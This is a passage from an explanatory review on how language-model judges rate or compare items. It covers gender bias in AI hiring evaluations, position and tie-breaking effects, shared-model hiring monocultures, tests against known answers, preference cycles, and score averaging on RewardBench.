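Other studies from 2026 found clear bias even when models rated candidates separately. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models rate Japanese résumés from 1 to 10, changing only the candidate's first name. Female names raised the overall rating by 0.16 points on average (paired d = 0.22). The effect was larger for GPT-4o (d = 0.38) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (d = 0.34), but was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B (d = 0.07).

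Under the same normal model, a d of 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of almost 59%, slightly more than the 56.9% in Rozado's comparisons. This shows that a bias can be visible in separate ratings, but not that separate ratings are more biased, because the studies used different models, résumés and languages.

In the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, the direction of the gender gap depended on the age of the model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited men 1.9 percentage points more often than women. Of the 12 newer models, ten significantly favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

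The direction of bias can also depend on the question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 about one candidate at a time. The models generally rated women as more qualified and hired them more often, but most of them offered women lower pay. An employer who checks only qualification ratings for bias would miss the bias in pay.

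### A hidden bias or a way to break ties

Rozado argues that biases may stay hidden when a model evaluates CVs one at a time and are more likely to surface when it has to choose. Another, less worrying explanation is that the model may rate two CVs as equally good and, because it must pick one, use whatever difference it finds. This would produce a consistent preference even if the difference barely affects how the model rates each CV.

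The effects of position, labels and pronouns support this second explanation. The label A had a 52.3% win rate, which few people would attribute to a hidden prejudice. If a forced choice can produce a preference based on a label, it could also produce one based on a name.

But tie-breaking alone doesn't explain the preference for women. The models also rate women higher when they score candidates separately and don't have to choose between them. The models Rozado tested favoured women more in professions where women are more common in the United States (r = 0.48). An arbitrary rule for breaking ties wouldn't vary by profession in this way, so stereotypes about jobs probably play a part.

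The preference also depends on whether being chosen is good or bad for the person. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in situations other than hiring. The models chose women 56.4% of the time when the outcome was good, such as a promotion or a loan, and 48.7% of the time when it was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction.

A model that names the woman whenever two people seem equal would choose women for both good and bad outcomes. If it only favored better outcomes for women, it would choose men for the bad outcomes about 56% of the time. The results fall between these two predictions, so the model may have both tendencies. If each is equally strong for good and bad outcomes, the preference for better outcomes for women accounts for about 4 percentage points and the tendency to name women for about 2.5. However, the documents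 for the bad outcomes may have differed more clearly, leaving less room for gender to affect the choice.

In the same study, stating the candidates' ethnicity had almost no effect on the models' choices, even though the models still had to pick someone, so not every visible difference becomes a tie-breaker.

The most plausible interpretation is that these models have a small preference for women, which determines many forced choices between candidates who would tie if rated separately. As with dialect, comparing candidates makes the bias easier to detect but exaggerates the difference in their qualifications.

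Tests with unequal candidates could further separate the two explanations. If the favoured name adds 0.17 standard deviations of the comparison's noise to a candidate's lead, having that name instead of the other one raises the win rate between equal candidates from 43% to 57%. For a candidate already ahead by one standard deviation, the win rate rises from 80% to 88%. If the name only breaks ties, it should have no effect once the judge detects that one candidate is better. Remeli and Hardt found that pattern for repetitive text, which stopped mattering when only one answer was correct.

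Rozado's experiments can't settle this, because the CVs were so closely matched that neither candidate was clearly better. Bohnet and colleagues left this case out when they studied people. It is common among finalists for a job, but less common in a large pool of applicants.

### When many employers use the same model

If two candidates are equally good, an employer loses nothing by choosing between them by name or by the order in which they are listed. But applicants can lose a lot if many employers use the same rule. Suppose someone is a finalist for ten jobs and faces one equally good rival each time. If every employer tosses a coin, the person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten jobs, but if every employer uses a model that always breaks ties against something in the person's CV, the person is certain to lose them all.

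Position bias could have the same effect. If employers list applicants alphabetically, a judge that prefers the first CV will keep favouring people whose surnames come early in the alphabet. The gender preference is much weaker than a fixed rule, but a win rate of 56.9% would still give women 138 more jobs than men in every 1,000 such decisions.

Different language models also tend to agree about applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated up to 20 firms with the same job description, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, random and independent rankings would leave only about 0.3% of applicants without an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because a weak applicant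 should rank low everywhere, but agreement about a trivial feature is harder to defend.

Researchers have also observed such exclusion in real hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied applicants whom several employers had screened with models from the company pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. In a simulation where everyone applied for every position, each applicant got at least one recommendation, so the outcome also depends on where people apply. The study measures exclusion from all causes and doesn't isolate the effect of breaking ties.

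How much harm a shared hiring algorithm does is disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the objection that such an algorithm can shut someone out of every job, and gives the example of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one firm after another because they used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. But the paper focuses on who ends up with a job, and questions how serious the general problem is. If employers fill the same number of positions either way, a shared algorithm only changes who gets hired.

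That reply is less convincing when applicants are tied. A shared rule for breaking ties can reject the same people repeatedly, whereas a random choice would spread the losses among equally good applicants. Employers could choose at random whenever the judge rates two applicants equally, but if the judge must always name a winner, its output doesn't show which applicants are tied.

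## Tests against known answers: when comparison is more accurate

When two CVs are equally good, neither choice is correct, so a judge's preference between them can't show that it has detected a real difference. Questions with known answers allow a better test. If a judge detects real differences when it compares two items, its choices should be right more often than the order implied by its answers about each item separately. Comparison is more accurate in this way for some questions and judges but not for others.

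### Ordering political parties without placing them

A model may correctly identify which of two parties cares more about the environment, but not how much either one cares. Attia and Chudziak tested this in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) with four large parties each from Japan and South Korea. Their answer key came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders split each party's election manifesto into short statements and assign each to a policy category. The share of a manifesto's statements in a category shows how much the party emphasized that issue, but not which side it took. Attia and Chudziak sorted these shares into four levels: below 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 10%, and above 10%.

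Seven models, including Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered questions about how much political parties emphasized ten issues. The prompts did not include the parties' manifestos, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Each absolute prompt named one party, and the model rated its emphasis on an issue from "not really addressed" to "a core priority". Each comparative prompt named all four parties in a country, and the model picked the one that emphasized the issue most and the one that emphasized it least.

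The table leaves out one issue, "economic goals". Coders use it only for statements that fit no more specific category, so parties with detailed economic plans score low on it. A fixed answer means the same reply to every question, such as "not really addressed".

| Task | Models | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
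| Give one party's exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Give one party's level to within one step | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models ordered parties much better than a fixed answer would, but placed them worse than a fixed answer would. Refusals explain little of the poor placement. Claude Sonnet declined to place a party more than half the time, but leaving out all refusals raises the models' placement accuracy only to 26%.

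The advantage in ordering is smaller than it looks in the table. The 22.2% baseline comes from naming the same party as the winner in both countries, which is always wrong in one of them. Naming the most frequent winner in each country would be right about 39% to 44% of the time. The models still beat that, and they reached 69.6% on the six issues where the parties clearly differed.

The same calculation shows that neither position bias nor familiarity can fully explain the 58%. A model that always named the first party on a fixed list, or always named the best-known one, would be right at most 44% of the time. Both habits could still have affected individual answers, because Attia and Chudziak report shuffling the order of the parties only in a follow-up experiment, and their only control for familiarity was to choose large parties.

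The models usually gave levels that were too high. They called an issue a moderate or core priority 72% of the time, while the manifestos supported this only 34% of the time. If a model overrates every party by the same amount, the order stays correct. When the separate placements put a single party on top, that party was correct 53% of the time, compared with 60% for direct comparisons on the same questions. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

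However, the placements produced a single top party in only 36 of the 126 combinations of model, country and issue. In the others, parties presumably tied for the top level or the model declined to place them. Comparison's main advantage was therefore that it nearly always produced an order, as we would expect when separate ratings are coarse.

The models may also have misunderstood the scale. The prompt described the levels in words and apparently didn't mention that a core priority meant more than 10% of a manifesto. Accuracy rose to 95.6% in the follow-up experiment, but that prompt stated all four parties' true levels, so a model could copy the answer. A better test would state the percentages behind the labels, much as Hsee told students the usual range of distortion in CD players.

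The manifestos confirm the order, so the comparative prompts detected a real difference between the parties. But they never asked how far apart the parties were, so the study doesn't show that comparison measures the size of a difference accurately.

### Choosing the better of two sentences

The question a speaker is answering can determine which word to stress. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the natural reply is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator", though both are good English on their own. For *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

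The study tested 17 models with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. In forced choice, the model received the context and both sentences and chose the better one. Pasternak ran each pair in both orders and combined the probabilities. In the yes/no version, the model received one sentence at a time and judged whether it was acceptable in the context.

Forced choice was generally more accurate, especially with larger models. The largest Gemma 4 model had the best result, 95.3%. In a second experiment, Pasternak marked the stress with random strings of symbols, which the models would rarely have seen in training. Accuracy on the yes/no questions fell to roughly chance, while larger models still did well in forced choice.

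Coarse answers can't explain the gap. A model that says "yes" to both sentences seems to have tied them, but Pasternak used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves. The scoring rule counts a pair as correct if

log P(yes | better) − log P(no | better) > log P(yes | worse) − log P(no | worse)

where "better" and "worse" stand for the two sentences in their context. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 98% for the better sentence and 95% for the worse one, the pair counts as correct. The yes/no method therefore kept even small differences and still did worse.

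Pasternak suggests that seeing both sentences makes the criterion clearer. A model that reads only "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" may check the grammar and find nothing wrong. When it sees both versions, which differ only in stress, it can infer that the question is about stress. This resembles the theory of changed weights, and here the change improves the judgment because stress is what matters. A yes/no prompt that mentioned stress might close some of the gap, and Pasternak grants that better prompts could help.

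These pairs are unusually favourable to comparison because they contain no irrelevant differences that could mislead the judge. Small models also gained little from comparison and did poorly with both kinds of question. All 17 models tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the better sentence, so the small models had learned something about stress but couldn't use it well when asked for a judgment.

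### Hearing the same words in two tones

A customer who says "my order arrived today" may be delighted or annoyed, and a voice assistant should respond differently in each case. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested whether models that process audio can judge such responses. They used a speech generator to voice each of 189 sentences in two contrasting emotions, and produced a suitable response to each version.

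In one version of the test, the model received one recording and had to choose between the two responses. In the other, it received both recordings and had to match each to its response. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both versions. The table shows accuracy when the prompt told the model to pay attention to emotion and tone.

| Model | One recording | Both recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% |
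| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 47.1% | 54.1% |

The Gemini models did much better when given both recordings, but the other models hardly improved, so comparison can't make up for an ability that a model lacks. In a harder task, where the right response depended on when in a conversation the user became frustrated, Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4% with both recordings and 53.0% with one.

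The model sees two responses in both versions, and only the number of recordings changes, so this isn't quite a test of absolute against comparative prompting.

Thurstone's model predicts a much smaller gain from the extra evidence in a second recording alone. Suppose the two tones differ by Δ on some scale and each impression has noise σ. With one recording, the judge must decide which side of the midpoint the tone falls on, and is right with probability Φ(Δ / 2σ). With both, it is right with probability Φ(Δ / (σ√2)). An accuracy of 65.3% with one recording therefore implies 71% with two, far below the 91.0% that Gemini 3 Pro achieved.

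Part of the rest may come from a preference for one of the responses. A model that favors an apologetic response regardless of the recording's tone will choose it for both recordings and be right half the time. When the model has to match each recording to a different response, this preference cancels out. Miller and colleagues checked that the paired responses were similar in quality, but the median difference in relevance was one point on a 1-to-5 scale, so such a preference is possible.

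The models also failed to use abilities they had. Miller and colleagues asked each model to name the speaker's emotion and, separately, to choose the right response when given the emotion in writing. Gemini 3 Pro failed the one-recording test in 26% of the cases where it passed both checks.

The comparative result is evidence that the model can hear the difference, and playing it both recordings is the way to test for that ability. But anyone who plans to use the model on one recording at a time should test it that way, because the comparative result would greatly overstate its reliability.

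### When separate estimates beat direct comparison

Comparison can also lead a model to ignore facts it knows. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked for each river's length in a separate prompt and checked which was longer by the model's own figures. The test covered ten quantities, including the heights of buildings, the populations of cities and the hotness of peppers.

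The separate estimates gave the right order clearly more often than the direct comparisons did. The smallest models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, barely beat chance in direct comparisons, even though their estimates often implied the right answer. Better knowledge didn't guarantee better comparisons. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B ordered items more accurately by their estimates than some much larger models did, but were less accurate than those models in direct comparisons.

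Lehmann and colleagues identified three shortcuts: models tended to favour the item in a particular position, the more famous item, and the item whose name is more closely associated with words such as "tallest" or "biggest". The last shortcut would lead a model to favour Delhi's Red Fort (33 metres high) over Colonius, a tower in Cologne (266 metres).

Famous mountains are often taller, so the researchers built sets of questions in which each shortcut gave the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then divided the accuracy when a shortcut was right by the accuracy when it was wrong. Of the three shortcuts, position had the largest effect in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as accurate when the correct answer was in the position it preferred. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association.

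For the smallest models, a simple formula based only on these shortcuts predicted the choices better than the models' own estimates did. The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on their estimates, particularly when the two figures were far apart. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy in comparisons by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the shortcuts then had almost no effect on the two larger models. Even with reasoning, the models' choices sometimes contradicted their own estimates.

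Two details of the method put comparison at a disadvantage. Lehmann and colleagues scored each order of the items separately, so a model that always chose the first item got 50%. Combining both orders before scoring, as Pasternak did, would have removed some of the effect of position. When a model's estimate contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth, which made the separate estimates look more accurate than they were. Neither detail explains the effect of fame, which asking in both orders would not remove.

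Attia and Chudziak argue that their results differ because river lengths appear in print, while hardly anyone writes down what percentage of a manifesto concerns welfare. A model can overlook a length it knows, but it may never have learned the percentage. This is plausible, but 36 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two methods. The answer format also matters, because a length in kilometres can distinguish almost any two rivers, while a scale with four levels of emphasis often gives several parties the same rating. If a judge knows a precise figure for each item, asking for the figures and comparing them afterwards is likely to work better than asking the judge to compare the items directly.

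### Preference cycles

Separate scores always put items in a consistent order. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. But a judge that compares items in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

This can happen when the judge weighs several criteria. Suppose three answers have the following scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
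| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge that picks whichever answer is better on more criteria will prefer A to B, because A is more accurate and clearer. For similar reasons, it will prefer B to C and C to A. All three preferences could be stable, with win rates of 100%, even though each answer's scores add up to 6 and a judge that compared totals would rate the answers equal.

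In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues counted how often two Llama 3 models, judging chatbot answers from the UltraFeedback collection, preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. The model with 8 billion parameters was inconsistent in this way in 10.8% of samples, and the one with 70 billion in 7.6%. The rates were lower, at 8.5% and 6.0%, when the models judged only how well the answers followed instructions.

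The count may include ties between A and C, which are not true cycles. Random error can produce cycles too. A judge that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce one 25% of the time. But random error can't explain all cycles, since Chawla and colleagues found patterns of choice that no single score with independent noise could produce.

Tripathi and colleagues also had the models rank three answers, then replaced one of them and checked whether the order of the other two changed. When the replaced answer came last in the prompt, the order reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger one. When the replaced answer came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Absolute prompting avoids this problem because the prompt contains no other answer.

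If the criterion has a true order, as river length does, at least one verdict in every cycle is wrong. A cycle in judgments of overall quality may instead mean that no single order exists. Either way, ranking answers by their win rates produces a list that hides the contradiction. Comparing all three pairs in a sample of triples would show how common cycles are.

### Averaging over all the scores a judge might give

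Many comparisons between the two methods put absolute prompting at an unnecessary disadvantage by using only the score that the judge prints. For example, the two kettle answers both got a 6, but their token-weighted scores, which average over every rating the judge might have given, were 5.9 and 6.2.

Wang and colleagues measured how much this loss matters on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is labelled as better. The table shows accuracy, with each tie counted as half right. Each figure is the better of two results, with and without written reasoning before the verdict.

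| Judge | Separate, most likely score | Side by side, most likely score | Separate, average score | Side by side, average score | Naming the better answer, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 75.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |

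When the most likely scores were used, every judge was more accurate with side-by-side scoring than with separate scoring. When average scores were used, separate scoring was more accurate, though only slightly for GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. Much of the apparent advantage of comparison on this test therefore came from discarding information in the separate scores.

The exception is GPT-4o, which was most accurate when it simply named the better answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be fairly capable to make good use of a second answer. The result also depends on the test. On MT-Bench, averaging improved separate scoring too, but GPT-4o still did better with comparisons, and Mistral-7B did much better with side-by-side scoring.

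A longer scale is a poor substitute for averaging because it does not reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 1–9 scale with a 1–99 scale, the share of pairs tied on their most likely score fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

Written reasoning can also remove the information that averaging uses. Once a judge has written that an answer is excellent, it puts nearly all its probability on one high score, even if it could just as easily have started with a criticism. When judges scored answers separately on RewardBench, leaving out the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points using the mean score, but only 1.4 points using the most likely score. Small judges that had to name the better answer did worse without reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 48.8%, which is no better than guessing.

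A researcher with a small judge is therefore better off having it score each answer separately, without reasoning first, and averaging the possible scores weighted by the judge's probabilities. A stronger judge may still benefit from comparing answers. All four judges date from 2024, and current models often reason before they answer, so how strong a judge must be to benefit from comparison has probably changed.

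Averaging doesn't remove bias from separate scores. If a confident tone slightly raises the probability of a high score, it will also raise the average, just as a real difference in quality would.

### Unstable preferences between similar texts

Even a correct comparison of two texts may reveal little about the models that wrote them, because a model writes a different answer each time. A judge may prefer model A's summary of an article in one pair and model B's in the next. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) showed raters five pairs of summaries of the same news article, each pair from the same two models. The raters picked the same model all five times in only 46% of cases.

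That is still far more often than chance. If every choice were a coin toss, a rater would pick the same model five times in a row in about 6% of cases. The raters were also not necessarily contradicting themselves, because the summaries were different each time and each model may have written the better one in some pairs.

To predict when this will happen, Ghosh and colleagues measure how easily someone could tell two models' answers apart. They call the measure separability:

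separability = max(similarity within A, similarity within B) − similarity between A and B

Here "similarity within A" is the average similarity between several answers that model A gives to the same prompt. If similarity is 0.8 within A, 0.7 within B, and 0.5 between the two models' answers, the separability is 0.3. Separability is low when all the answers look alike, or when each model's own answers vary so much that neither has a recognizable style.

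When separability was 0.2 or less, most sets of human ratings favoured A in some pairs and B in others. At around 0.4, fewer than half did. Three judge models showed a similar pattern and were slightly less consistent than people on average. In one exception, the judge models always chose GPT-3.5's summary over the older FLAN-T5-XXL's, even for articles where people sometimes preferred FLAN-T5-XXL's. Two of the three judges were GPT models, so they may have favoured a familiar style.

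Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving such comparisons less weight in Elo ratings. Under their formula, a comparison with a separability of 0.4 has the normal weight, one with 0.2 has slightly less than half that weight, and one with 0.7 has about 1.7 times that weight. In a small trial, this narrowed the gaps between the models, but nobody knew the true ranking, so we can't tell from the trial whether the new ratings were more accurate.

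Instability of this kind does limited harm if researchers use many pairs, because preferences that go both ways bring the win rate closer to 50%. A consistent preference between similar texts needs more scrutiny. The judge may have detected a small but real advantage, or it may be responding to a habit that appears in every answer from one model, such as longer sentences. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with an answer key, but not with more samples from the same two models.
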